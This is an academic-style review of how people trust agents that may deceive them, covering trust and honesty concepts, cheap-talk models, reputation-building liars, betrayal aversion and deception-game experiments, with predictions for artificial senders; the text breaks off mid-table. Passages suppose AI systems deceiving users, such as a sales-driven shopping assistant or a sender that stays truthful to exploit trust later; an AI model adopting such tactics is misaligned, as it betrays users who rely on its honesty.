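# Human trust in AI systems that may deceive, and tolerance of their deception

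## Trust, deception and the expectation of honesty

Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied how people decide whether to believe someone who could be lying to them. The possible liar in these studies has mostly been another person, but as artificial agents have learned to bluff, advise and persuade, researchers have begun to repeat the work with machines in that role. In both cases, the listener's response depends on how likely she thinks a lie is and whether she thinks it would be acceptable for the other party to lie to her.

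A poker player with a full house tells an opponent who is deciding whether to call a large bet, "You have nothing to worry about." A medical assistant who has just seen an alarming blood result says the same to the patient. Both speakers know that the sentence is false and want the listener to believe it. The poker opponent who calls and loses may blame his own judgement and play another hand. The patient, once she finds out, has a grievance against the clinic and good reason to doubt the next thing she hears there, because she could expect the assistant to be honest in a way that the card player could not expect of his opponent. Hawley (2015), in *Trust and distrust between patient and doctor*, argues that healthy trust requires a good understanding of which expectations are reasonable. Most of the concepts below make such expectations precise.

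### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will happen. A person can do this even while doubting that it will, according to the philosopher Richard Holton, whose view is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry. She only has to plan around it, as a climber does with her rope. Trust requires something more than reliance, and philosophers disagree about what. For Holton it is a stance in which the truster treats the other as a person responsible for what she does, and is ready to feel betrayed if she fails. For Katherine Hawley it is a belief that the other person has a commitment to do what she is trusted to do. *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (Hawley, 2016) contrasts trusting a friend to turn up for coffee with relying on the coffee to stay awake. It makes sense to resent the friend for not coming but not to resent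 the coffee for failing to work, although one might fairly resent a barista who served decaf by mistake.

Both proposals face counterexamples. Hawley challenges Holton's with the case of a man who comes to rely on his partner to cook every night. He treats her as a responsible person, but she has never committed to cooking, and he need not feel betrayed if she doesn't. Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley is a sailor in the water who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats. The rescuers kept to their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. In this report, trust means accepting vulnerability to an agent because one expects it to meet a commitment or to act well towards one. The second half of that definition covers the sailor's case. Reliance means acting as if something will behave in a certain way, without thinking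 that it owes one anything.

Psychologists usually work with a looser notion. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, quotes a popular definition of trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. This definition does not mention commitment, so an experimenter who adopts it may count as trust what Hawley would call reliance. The difference matters most with machines. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Karen Jones's 1996 claim that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", while machinery can merely be relied on. A person who follows a chatbot's advice could be trusting it or merely relying on it, and a record of whether she followed the advice does not show which.

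The same distinction applies to believing what someone says. Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief about the outcome, from affective trust, which can be betrayed. A listener can treat a statement like a thermometer reading, as a sign that something is probably true, or she can take the speaker's word for it. In the second case, she will feel let down if she learns that the speaker guessed wildly, even if the guess was right.

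### Lying, deceiving and two kinds of expectation

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception is broader and covers any attempt to cause a false belief, successful or not, whether by a false statement, a selective truth or a misleading act. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Mary has deceived John without lying. A person can also lie without expecting to deceive anyone, by telling a bald-faced lie that they know nobody will believe. Someone who says something false but sincerely believes it is neither lying nor deceiving.

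Expecting a speaker to be honest can likewise mean two different things. A predictive expectation is the probability a listener gives to the speaker's telling the truth. A normative expectation is the belief that the speaker ought to tell the truth in this setting. Margaret Urban Walker used the distinction to explain trust itself: when people hold someone responsible, they expect her to act as she should as well as to act as they foresee. In Hawley's example, a noisy neighbour promises to turn off her music at midnight, and Hawley knows from experience that she never keeps such promises. Hawley's predictive expectation is close to zero, but she still believes the neighbour ought to keep her promise. She therefore distrusts the neighbour, whereas she merely has low expectations of her worn-out car. The opposite case is a poker player who is too nervous ever to bluff. His opponents can predict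 that his bets are honest, although he doesn't owe them honesty.

Everyday talk has many smaller exemptions from the expectation of honesty. Stairs (2024), in *Nicholas Laskowski*, describes a woman with a raging migraine who meets an acquaintance in a shop and answers "Fine" when he asks how she is. Her answer is false, but polite custom lets people set the rule aside, and he had no claim to details about her health. Campaign promises are a harder case. Laskowski suggests that a politician who promises what he knows he will not do is "perhaps" not being dishonest, depending on the norms that voters and politicians have settled on, and he adds that stronger norms would have been better. If he is right, long experience of lying can weaken the belief that the liars ought to stop. Whether people expect honesty can therefore affect whether they think it is owed, although the two are separate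 in principle.

### Two accounts of an honest act

Nathan Robert Howard and N. G. Laskowski offer a general explanation of why the norm shifts between settings. According to their abstract, reprinted in the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), they take games as their model of honesty and dishonesty. Being dishonest is cheating in a broad sense, and being honest is upholding the rules. They reject lying as the model for all dishonesty because bullshit and brazen dishonesty fit it badly and because honesty takes more than the absence of dishonesty.

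Nejati-Mehr and colleagues quote definitions on which an act is honest towards someone if, by following the norms of an activity, it vindicates the trust she is entitled to under the "unspoken agreement" behind that activity. A dishonest act violates that trust by culpably breaking the norms. Stairs explains that assertion could not exist as a practice unless people normally believed what they asserted, so an assertion entitles the hearer to trust that the speaker believes it. If a friend shames a man by telling the truth about him, he may have trusted her to keep quiet, but the practice of assertion gave him no right to her silence. On these definitions, honesty is also relative to a practice and a person. In one of Howard and Laskowski's examples, an accountant promises her boss that she will lie to the auditors, and then does. By lying, she vindicates her boss's trust but violates the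 auditors'.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues accept most of this but object that it ties honesty too closely to what people owe one another, when some honesty goes beyond that. In one of their examples, a businessman notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his partner's profits instead of the agreed 16%, and he points out the error at his own expense. The example is weaker than it looks, because an earlier agreement is the sort of thing that creates an entitlement. Their example of footballers is stronger. In a professional match, referees are there to enforce the rules, and nobody thinks a player who silently accepts a mistaken penalty has broken trust. Yet players who correct the referee, as Robbie Fowler and Miroslav Klose did, win praise for unusual honesty.

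Howard and Laskowski's definition of dishonesty requires culpability, so it implies that someone who blamelessly lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding has not been dishonest. It seems more natural to call the lie dishonest and justified. The last objection concerns dishonesty with oneself. Howard and Laskowski hold that a person who cheats at solitaire has given herself permission and so violates no entitlement. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that the same excuse would cover every case of self-deception, and that a player who set out to play solitaire and then cheats has given herself a reason not to trust herself.

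Their revision drops both entitlement and culpability. An act is honest towards someone insofar as it is suitable for building or maintaining her trust that the agent will cooperate in the purpose of their shared activity, by giving her objective reasons for that trust. A dishonest act gives her objective reasons for distrust. Honesty and dishonesty both come in degrees. Reasons are objective if a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would weigh them in advising her. Telling a truth so unlikely that the listener takes it for a lie is therefore still honest, and a swindler who spends months being helpful in order to rob his victim later is dishonest even while her trust in him grows. Participants often cannot apply this standard because it depends on motives and facts hidden from them. An experimenter who has programmed the sender knows those facts, but the person receiving the messages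 usually does not.

### The poker bluff and the limits of its licence

Howard and Laskowski hold that a bluff in poker is dishonest as an assertion, because the player represents her hand as something it is not, but that it still vindicates the other players' trust. The other players count on her to follow rules that allow bluffing and in a sense call for it. Stacking the deck would violate that trust. The charge of dishonesty fits a spoken bluff best, since a silent raise on a weak hand is hardly an assertion in the ordinary sense.

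The revised definition gives much the same result. The shared activity is a game of poker, and a player who bluffs within the rules gives her opponents reason to go on trusting her to play properly. She also gives them reason to discount what she says about her cards, but helping them learn her cards was never part of the activity. The medical assistant's purpose, by contrast, is to give the patient information she can act on, and his false reassurance is dishonest on both accounts. The accounts would disagree if the clinic's manager had forced the assistant to lie with a credible threat of harm. Under Howard and Laskowski's definition he would not be dishonest, whereas Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would call him dishonest but excuse him.

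A careless assistant who only glances at the result, believes that all is well and says so has not lied. But Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation the requirement that a speaker not assert something if she has reason to believe that the listener, given the stakes, would not rely on evidence like hers. By this standard, an assistant who knows how briefly he looked is not fully honest, even though he believes what he says. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues consider the norms for AI systems unclear because how much a speaker must disclose depends on her role, and the social role of AI systems is unsettled.

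Licensed deception is deception that the rules of an activity permit, and that permission has limits. *Telling Lies and Getting Paid*, a column in Card Player, reports that home poker games differ over the question "How many did you draw?" Some require a true answer, some require no answer, and some accept a lie. *Honour Among Thieves*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a player who won a hand by claiming four aces while holding a seven and a six. His opponent folded, saw the cards and lost his temper. The article sides with the loser and compares the players to boxers, who agree to take punches during the bout but not between rounds.

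The gambler Phil Ivey tricked a croupier into handling the cards as he wished by making her think that what she did was irrelevant. The UK Supreme Court treated this as fixing the deck, and therefore as cheating, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Gambler whose persuasion influenced card selection deemed to have cheated*. The court also held that cheating does not require dishonesty, according to Maastricht University's summary of the judgment. This does not refute Howard and Laskowski's proposal, because they explain dishonesty through cheating and need not claim that everything the law counts as cheating is dishonest.

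### Tolerating deception

Tolerance of deception can be behavioural, which means continuing to deal with an agent that one knows or suspects to be deceptive, or stated, which means judging the deception acceptable. Poker players commonly show both towards a bluffer. A patient who stays with a clinic that misled her because the next one is two hours away shows only behavioural tolerance. Hawley observes that people with few resources may have to trust others because they have no alternative, while those who are better off can recover more easily from a mistake. Continued dealing is therefore weak evidence of approval unless the person could easily have left. Stated approval is also weak evidence of what someone will do, since a person may tell an interviewer that a kind lie is acceptable and still leave an adviser who tells her one.

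### Calibration and discrimination

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how often the agent deserves it. Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, means believing an agent's true messages more often than its false ones. Suppose a sender transmits 100 messages, of which 80 are true. If a listener believes 80 of them, her trust is calibrated. But if she picks those 80 at random, she will believe about 64 of the true messages and 16 of the 20 false ones, which is 80% of each kind, so she shows no discrimination. The table compares her with three other listeners.

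| Listener | True messages believed (of 80) | False messages believed (of 20) | Gap between the two rates | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 0 points | 68 |
| Believes everything | 80 | 20 | 0 points | 80 |
| Wary, with some skill | 60 | 2 | 65 points | 78 |
| Never wrong | 80 | 0 | 100 points | 100 |

The random believer and the listener who is never wrong both believe 80 messages, so they would look the same in a study that reported only the share of messages believed. The listener who believes everything trusts too much on average but still judges more messages correctly than the random believer does. How well she does overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If believing a falsehood is ten times as harmful as rejecting a truth, her errors add up to 200 units of harm, against 176 for the random believer and 40 for the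 wary listener, who rejects 20 truths but accepts only two lies. Making people more suspicious is therefore not an improvement in itself. A warning that lowers belief in true and false messages alike can bring average trust closer to the right level without helping anyone spot a lie.

### What the evidence measures

Research on trust and deception uses four main kinds of measurement. In games played for money, researchers record how much people stake on another player's word or goodwill. In advice experiments, they record whether people follow a recommendation, and preferably whether they changed an earlier answer to do so, since otherwise the agreement may be coincidence. In ratings of trust or honesty, people report their own attitudes, which may concern the agent's competence as easily as its sincerity. In approval surveys, people judge whether a deception was acceptable, so their answers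 reflect the normative expectation (that others should be honest) far more than the predictive one (that they will be).

Experiments that David Dunning and Detlef Fetchenhauer published in 2009 show how far measures of trust can diverge within one group of people. Each participant could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner, in which case it became $20 and the partner either returned $10 or kept everything. Dunning and colleagues report that participants in the first study put the chance of getting money back at 45% on average, and said they would need a 62% chance of winning to gamble the same $5 in a lottery. Based on each participant's answers, only 30% should have handed over the money, but 64% did, and 79% of the partners repaid them. In the second study the average estimate was 59%, 56% of participants handed over the money and 90% of partners repaid it. The stated probabilities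 alone would have made these people seem cynical, although their behaviour looked generous.

Dunning and colleagues attribute the gap to a norm that makes people reluctant to imply, by withholding trust, that a stranger lacks integrity. They cite a similar effect in financial advice, where clients who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest can find it harder to reject the advice because a refusal would look like an accusation. A client may therefore follow advice she does not believe. It is an open question whether people feel the same embarrassment towards a machine. If they do not, the same behaviour may reflect different attitudes towards a person and a machine.

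In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that trust in AI differs between systems, individuals and contexts, so it is not a single thing. Someone can therefore report low trust in AI in general and still use one assistant heavily. Real stakes also matter. In Dunning and Fetchenhauer's game, more participants handed over the money when the dollars were real than said they would when the choice was hypothetical.

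## What theory predicts about believing a possible liar

In the simplest economic models of communication, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and he says whatever serves him best, with no obligation to tell the truth. The receiver only has to judge whether the message is likely enough to be true for her to act on it. Psychologists and behavioural economists have since added habits of belief and the pain of betrayal, and their theories do not all make the same prediction when the sender is a machine.

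### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that does not itself make speakers worse off or commit them to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. They looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

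If the sender's and receiver's interests are directly opposed, the receiver ignores the sender in every equilibrium. Crawford (2019) explains in *Deceived while Rational?* that if a message carried information, the receiver would use it to improve her own result, which would worsen the sender's, so he would do better to send noise. If their interests coincide, he has no reason to lie, and one equilibrium is for him to tell the truth and for her to believe him. But Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that a "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the sender's words bear no relation to the facts and the receiver rightly ignores them. Shared interests therefore make belief reasonable only if the sender is actually using his words to inform.

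Most advisers fall somewhere in between. Suppose a client should put a share θ of her savings into a fund, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the adviser knows θ. The client wants to invest θ, but the adviser earns a commission and wants her to invest more, θ + b. Each of them suffers a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the share she invests and the share they prefer. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate every one, so exact honesty cannot last. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium he can only reveal which of several intervals θ lies in.

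With a bias of b = 0.1, for example, he can tell her whether θ is below or above 0.3. She then invests the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.15 if he says "low" and 0.65 if he says "high". When θ is exactly 0.3, he wants her to invest 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so he gains nothing by lying. When θ is 0.2, he wants her to invest 0.3. He truthfully says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The boundary between two intervals is at 1/2 − 2b. Halving the bias to 0.05 allows three intervals, while at a bias of 1/4 or more she learns nothing from him.

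Some messages can be credible even when the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods, wants only to make a sale, and knows which good the buyer would value more. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can believe him on that, although praising both would be useless. In Wolitzky's example, this information raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off.

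Real people do not discount messages as much as these models predict. Crawford reports that in laboratory versions of the game, advisers are more truthful and clients more credulous than in any equilibrium. He explains this with a model in which people start from the literal meaning of a message and think only a few steps ahead. The most naive adviser reports θ, and the most naive client believes him. A slightly shrewder adviser adds b, and a client who expects this subtracts b. An adviser who foresees the subtraction adds 2b. Because people stop reasoning after a few steps, advisers remain somewhat truthful and clients somewhat trusting.

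Suspicion can also be exploited. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming waits in ambush along the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. The fires accurately signal where the ambush is, but they deceive Cao Cao because he expects a lie. In Crawford's model, a sophisticated sender aims his message at the most common type of unsophisticated receiver. If such receivers are common enough, he can sometimes fool a sophisticated one too.

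### When a message is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that a message is true. If the receiver acts on a true message she gains G, if she acts on a false one she loses L, and if she ignores it she stays where she was. Acting pays on average if pG − (1 − p)L > 0. Rearranging gives the rule:

p > L / (G + L)

The threshold is 1/2 when the possible gain and loss are equal, 3/4 when the loss is three times the gain, and 9/10 when the loss is nine times the gain. The rule applies to a receiver who cares only about her average result, and a person who dislikes risk would want a higher probability. The probability is about the truth of this message rather than the sender's character, since even a habitual liar may have no reason to lie today.

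Because the threshold depends on the stakes, actions are a poor guide to beliefs. Suppose two patients both think there is an 80% chance that a clinic's reassurance is true. For the first, the harm from a wrong reassurance would be twice the benefit of skipping a follow-up test, so her threshold is 0.67 and she should skip it. For the second, the harm would be ten times the benefit, so her threshold is 0.91 and she should take the test. An observer who recorded only their actions might conclude that one trusted the clinic and the other did not.

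### A liar who builds credit

The rule is only as good as the receiver's estimate of p, and a patient liar can distort that estimate. Suppose that half of all senders always tell the truth and the rest are liars. The receiver gets one message per round and afterwards learns whether it was true. She assumes that liars tell the truth half the time, at random. An honest sender is certain to send four true messages in a row, whereas on her assumption a liar would do so with a probability of only (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. After four true messages, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the sender is honest at

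(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16) = 16/17, or about 94%.

In the high-stakes fifth round, the receiver gains 10 by acting on a true message and loses 30 by acting on a false one, so the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. She thinks that even a liar would tell the truth half the time, so she puts the probability that the fifth message is true at 33/34, about 97%. She acts on it, with an expected gain of almost 9.

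But suppose that liars in fact stay truthful until the round that matters and then lie. Both kinds of sender are then certain to send four true messages, so she learns nothing from the record, and the probability that the sender is honest is still 1/2. If she acts, her expected payoff is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 30 = −10. A longer run of true messages would have made her more confident that the sender was honest, even though it would not have been evidence of honesty.

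In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed situations in which a receiver of information must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender earns credibility by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. In Crawford's summary, a friendly sender always tells the truth, while an enemy tells the truth until he has a sufficiently important opportunity to lie, and then exploits his reputation. Before that lie, the receiver benefits from the enemy's true messages, which is partly why long relationships can be worthwhile without a binding contract.

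German counter-intelligence seems to have planned something similar in the Second World War. After capturing radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, it kept using them to send Moscow accurate and important information. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, infer that the aim was to keep Moscow's trust in order to deceive it at a key moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got a warning to Moscow.

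A fully rational receiver would anticipate the tactic. If every liar waited for the fifth round, she would ignore the fifth message and the liars would gain nothing by waiting. Some would therefore lie earlier, while she was still listening. A clean record would then be evidence of honesty, because many liars would already have lied. In the worked example, four true messages would justify acting only if at least two thirds of the liars had lied by then, assuming the rest all lie in round five.

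The receiver in the example does not reason this far, but her assumption may still be correct on average, since a liar who sends four true messages and then four false ones tells the truth half the time. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models people whose knowledge of an opponent's strategy is correct but coarse, and who adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know. Someone who knows only the average rate of lying and applies it to every round will be deceived by this tactic, as many receivers were when Ettinger and Jehiel tested it in the laboratory.

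### Belief by default or vigilance

According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014, people seldom calculate a probability for each message, unlike the receiver described so far. They presume that others are honest and stop doing so only in certain circumstances. This makes communication efficient, and it usually works because most communication is honest. Levine adds in *Duped* that a few prolific liars are responsible for most deception, so people who believe others by default are right most of the time, though they are occasionally deceived.

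Whether it is better to believe people by default depends on the stakes. If 90% of messages are true, a person who believes everything will benefit on average as long as a false message harms her less than nine times as much as a true one helps her. When a false message would do more harm than that, believing by default is a mistake unless the high stakes make her suspicious. The 90% average is also a poor guide to a particular speaker's honesty if a few people tell most of the lies.

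In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue that people are more watchful than truth-default theory suggests. They say listeners assess how competent and well-meaning a speaker seems, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Part of their case is evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile, and communication would collapse. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. The evolutionary argument shows only that listeners need some defence, which may not require checking every message. A defender of truth-default theory can reply that occasional suspicion, together with penalties for liars who are found out, is enough to keep communication going.

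In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with the adaptive lie detector account, on which people reason in a Bayesian way from whatever information is available. They conclude that the two theories propose very different mental processes but make many of the same predictions about behaviour. For example, a listener who believes a stranger without thinking looks much like one who believes a stranger because most strangers have proved honest. An experiment could better distinguish the theories by making lies common, telling participants so, and testing whether belief falls before any message looks suspicious.

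### The cost of being betrayed

A person might believe a message is probably true and still not act on it, because being cheated would hurt more than losing the same money by bad luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested for this betrayal aversion. Each of 31 participants could take a certain $10 or trust a stranger, who would then either split $30 equally or keep $22 and leave the participant $8. Trusting could gain a participant $5 or lose $2, so it earns more on average than the certain $10 if the chance of an equal split is above a threshold of 2/7, or about 0.29.

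The researchers asked each participant for the lowest probability of meeting a trustworthy stranger at which they would take the risk. If the actual share of trustworthy strangers was lower than that, the participant received the guaranteed $10. In a second version, 29 people faced the same payoffs, but a draw of marbles replaced the stranger's choice and the other person only received the money. In a third, 25 people faced the draw with no other person involved.

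| Who or what decided the outcome | Mean probability required | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Marbles, with another person also paid | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Marbles, with nobody else involved | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The figure for the stranger was significantly higher than the other two. Taken literally, a threshold of 0.54 means that betrayal felt as bad as losing nearly $4 on top of the $2. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman, generally had higher thresholds for trusting a person than for trusting chance.

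Bohnet and Zeckhauser mention that a dislike of giving up control, the effort of judging a stranger, or discomfort at gaining money through someone's kindness could produce the same gap. Their data cannot separate these motives from a dislike of being betrayed. They favour betrayal as the explanation because in other experiments employers pay to punish workers who take a generous wage and then shirk, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

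In the $5 game described in the previous section, most participants handed over the money although their average estimate of the chance of repayment was below the threshold of one half, which seems to be evidence against betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, contrast betrayal aversion with the unease people feel when they signal distrust, which can lead them to trust someone they doubt. Both motives may be real. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants named a percentage and left the rest to the procedure, so none had to turn down a particular stranger.

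Betrayal aversion would not have protected the receiver in the worked example. She put the probability that the fifth message was true at 33/34, and her threshold would be that high only if betrayal hurt as much as losing another 300.

### Trusting more than the record warrants

Sometimes a receiver can learn whether a partner is reliable only by trusting him. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a partner always repays trust and a 40% chance that he never does, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 30. A single attempt loses 6 on average, so under the threshold rule the receiver should not trust him. But if ten rounds are available, the first attempt reveals which kind of partner he is, and a reliable one then brings in 10 in each of the other nine. Before the first attempt, those nine rounds are worth 54 on average, far more than the expected loss of 6.

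Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, make a similar argument about pairs of players who keep betraying each other. Each has good evidence that the other is untrustworthy, and if their trust matched it, they would go on betraying each other indefinitely. They can escape only if one cooperates despite that evidence and the other reciprocates.

To study such behaviour, they designed the multi-arm trust game, in which one player can invest in several partners at once. They recruited 44 people online and excluded 11 whose play looked erratic. In each of 120 rounds, a participant divided 40 points between herself and three partners, and the game quadrupled whatever a partner accepted. One partner was available in every round, another about every third round and the last about every sixth. For the first 70 rounds, all three returned three times what she had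 sent them. After that, the partners returned on average only as much as she had sent. All the partners were computer programs, but half of the participants believed they were people.

Participants steadily invested more in the partner who was always available and less in the other two, although all three were equally generous. When the returns fell, they sharply cut their investment in the favourite and temporarily sent more to the other two. Collins and Juvina interpret this as an attempt to build new trust where little existed. The label of over-trust is doubtful, however, because the neglected partners had repaid generously whenever they were available, and that record roughly warranted trying them once the favourite disappointed. The extra trust also earned nothing, because all three programs had changed at the same time, so the experiment is better evidence that people explore other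 partners than that they benefit from doing so.

Testing a partner also has limits, because it works only if he behaves in the test as he will later. The enemy in Sobel's model passes every test in which too little is at stake to make lying worthwhile. The receiver also doesn't always have to take a risk to learn about her partner. In the worked example, she finds out whether each message was true even if she ignores it, so she can build up a record of his honesty without relying on him.

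### Predictions for an artificial sender

Most of these theories were written about people, so applying them to a machine takes some interpretation. The table gives the most direct extension of each theory to AI, with a finding that would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction for an artificial sender | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Belief depends on how far the system's goals match the receiver's, whether or not it is a machine | Equal belief in systems with shared and opposed goals, when receivers know the goals |
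| Sobel's theory of credibility | A good record earns belief, but a rational receiver grows wary when a lie would pay well | Receivers who rely on a good record just as much when a lie would pay well |
| Truth-default theory | If the default extends to machines, people believe until something prompts suspicion | Widespread doubt before anything looks wrong |
| Epistemic vigilance | Belief follows signs of competence, motive and plausibility | Belief that ignores those signs |
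| Betrayal aversion | People need less assurance from a machine than from a person, if only people can betray them | Equal or higher thresholds for machines at the same odds |
| Trust as exploration | People take risks on an unproven system in order to learn about it | Refusal to try a system even when trials are cheap and informative |

Cheap-talk theory is hard to apply to an AI system because the system's goals are hard to know. A shopping assistant designed to increase its owner's sales resembles the adviser on commission, so a customer should discount its praise, though she might still believe it about which of two products suits her better. Truth-default theory is harder to extend. Levine limits it to humans communicating with other humans, so it does not strictly imply anything about a chatbot. The default should carry over if it is a response to fluent language, but if it rests on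 experience of human honesty, people may start out more suspicious of a machine.

Collins and Juvina found no overall difference in investment between participants who thought their partners were human and those who thought their partners were algorithms. With only 33 people in the analysis, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Betrayal aversion implies that people may trust a machine more than a person who is equally likely to let them down. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo tested this in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, where participants played a trust game with either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to unknown odds and beliefs about others' behaviour. The machine had no aims of its own, however, and people might feel differently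 about one that appeared to deceive them on purpose.

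## Deception games between people

To tell whether people treat a machine that may be lying differently than they treat a person, researchers need to know how people treat one another. Economists have studied this with sender-receiver games, laboratory versions of the cheap-talk models described above. Psychologists have also used trust games, in which one player risks money on another, to see what happens after a lie is discovered.

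### Gneezy's game

In 2005 the economist Uri Gneezy published the version of the deception game that many later experiments adapt. Two anonymous players, a sender and a receiver, face two options, A and B. Only the sender knows what each option pays. He must tell the receiver either that A will earn her more money than B or that B will earn her more than A. She then picks an option, which determines what both players earn. She never learns what the other option would have paid, so she cannot find out whether he lied.

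Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender. Gneezy varied how much a successful lie would earn the sender and cost the receiver.

| Option A (sender / receiver) | Option B (sender / receiver) | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% |
| $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% |
| $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% |

A lie gained the sender $1 in each of the first two versions, but only half as many senders lied when it would cost the receiver $10 instead of $1. Senders who cared only about their own money would have ignored that difference. Many people therefore seem to weigh the harm of a lie against its profit, which partly explains why laboratory senders are more honest than cheap-talk theory predicts.

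*Lying and Mistrust in the Continuous Deception Game* (Beck, 2020) reports that 78% of receivers in Gneezy's experiment followed the sender's message, and that 82% of the senders Gneezy asked beforehand expected them to. But the receivers did not know that their interests conflicted with the sender's, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat someone with an obvious motive to lie. In a similar game by Peeters and colleagues, which Beck also describes, 58% of receivers followed the message and 51% expected a lie, while 72% of senders lied.

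A sender who expects to be disbelieved can deceive by telling the truth. Matthias Sutter asked senders in a deception game how they thought the receiver would respond. Some had sent the true message because they expected the receiver to distrust it and choose the option that paid the sender more. This is deception as defined here, because those senders were trying to cause a false belief. An experimenter who counts only false messages will therefore overestimate how many senders are honest.

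### Honesty until the round that matters

Gneezy's players met only once, so a sender had no chance to earn trust before abusing it. Ettinger and Jehiel gave senders that chance, in a game much like the previous section's worked example of a liar who first builds trust.

Each pair played twenty rounds, and the fifth counted five times as much as any other. In every round the truth was either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The sender saw it and reported one of the two numbers. The receiver then chose any number between 0 and 1, and at the end of the round she learned whether the message had been true. Her earnings fell with the square of her distance from the truth, so if the message was "1" and she thought it 80% likely to be true, her best choice was 0.8. The distance between the message and her choice, here 0.2, therefore shows how likely she thought a lie was.

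In each baseline session, ten receivers faced eight human senders and two computer programs that always told the truth. The human senders earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the truth, but receivers did not know this. They did know that one sender in five was a truthful program and that the human senders told about ten lies in twenty rounds. The software gave each human sender a quota of 9, 10 or 11 false messages. Each session had five games of twenty rounds, and everyone changed partners between games. Across the baseline and several variants, 417 people took part between 2007 and 2019, most of them students in Paris.

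In the baseline, 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who told their first lie earlier.

After catching a sender in a lie, receivers put the chance that his next message was false at 0.475 on average, close to the correct figure of one half. They were less accurate about senders who had not yet lied. Their average estimate of the chance of a lie from such a sender fell from 0.33 in the first round to just under 0.29 in the fifth. Yet out of every 100 receivers, about 22 were facing a human who would use the tactic and 20 were facing a program, so a clean record before the fifth round meant roughly even odds of a lie. In the ordinary rounds, receivers made the opposite mistake and were more suspicious of an honest-looking sender than his record warranted.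 Even after 15 or more true messages, they still put the chance of a lie at 6% or higher.

The averages combine two kinds of receiver. Among those who had seen four true messages, 57% had trust that rose or held steady through the fifth round. Another 24% followed the same pattern for four rounds, then turned cautious in the fifth. Expected earnings over the first five rounds were 695 points for the cautious group and 615 for the steadily trusting group.

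### Why standard theory fails here

The standard prediction comes from the game's sequential equilibrium, in which every player does the best they can at each point and holds correct beliefs about how the others play. Waiting until the fifth round to lie is no longer worthwhile if every hostile sender does it, so some lie earlier. In equilibrium, a hostile sender earns the same whichever of the first five rounds he picks for his first lie. He lies in the first round with probability 0.48. If he has not yet lied, he does so with probability 0.46 in the second round, 0.39 in the third and 0.20 in the fourth. The remaining 14% of hostile senders first lie in the fifth. Receivers who have seen no lie should put the chance of one at 0.08 in the fourth round and 0.35 in the fifth.

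Ettinger and Jehiel found that twice as many senders used the tactic as the equilibrium predicts. These senders also earned more than the others, although the equilibrium predicts equal earnings. Most receivers also did not suddenly become more cautious in the fifth round. The variants of the game provide a further test, because the equilibrium predicts how the tactic's popularity should change with the rules.

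| Version | Tactic predicted in equilibrium | Tactic observed | Receivers who turned cautious in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
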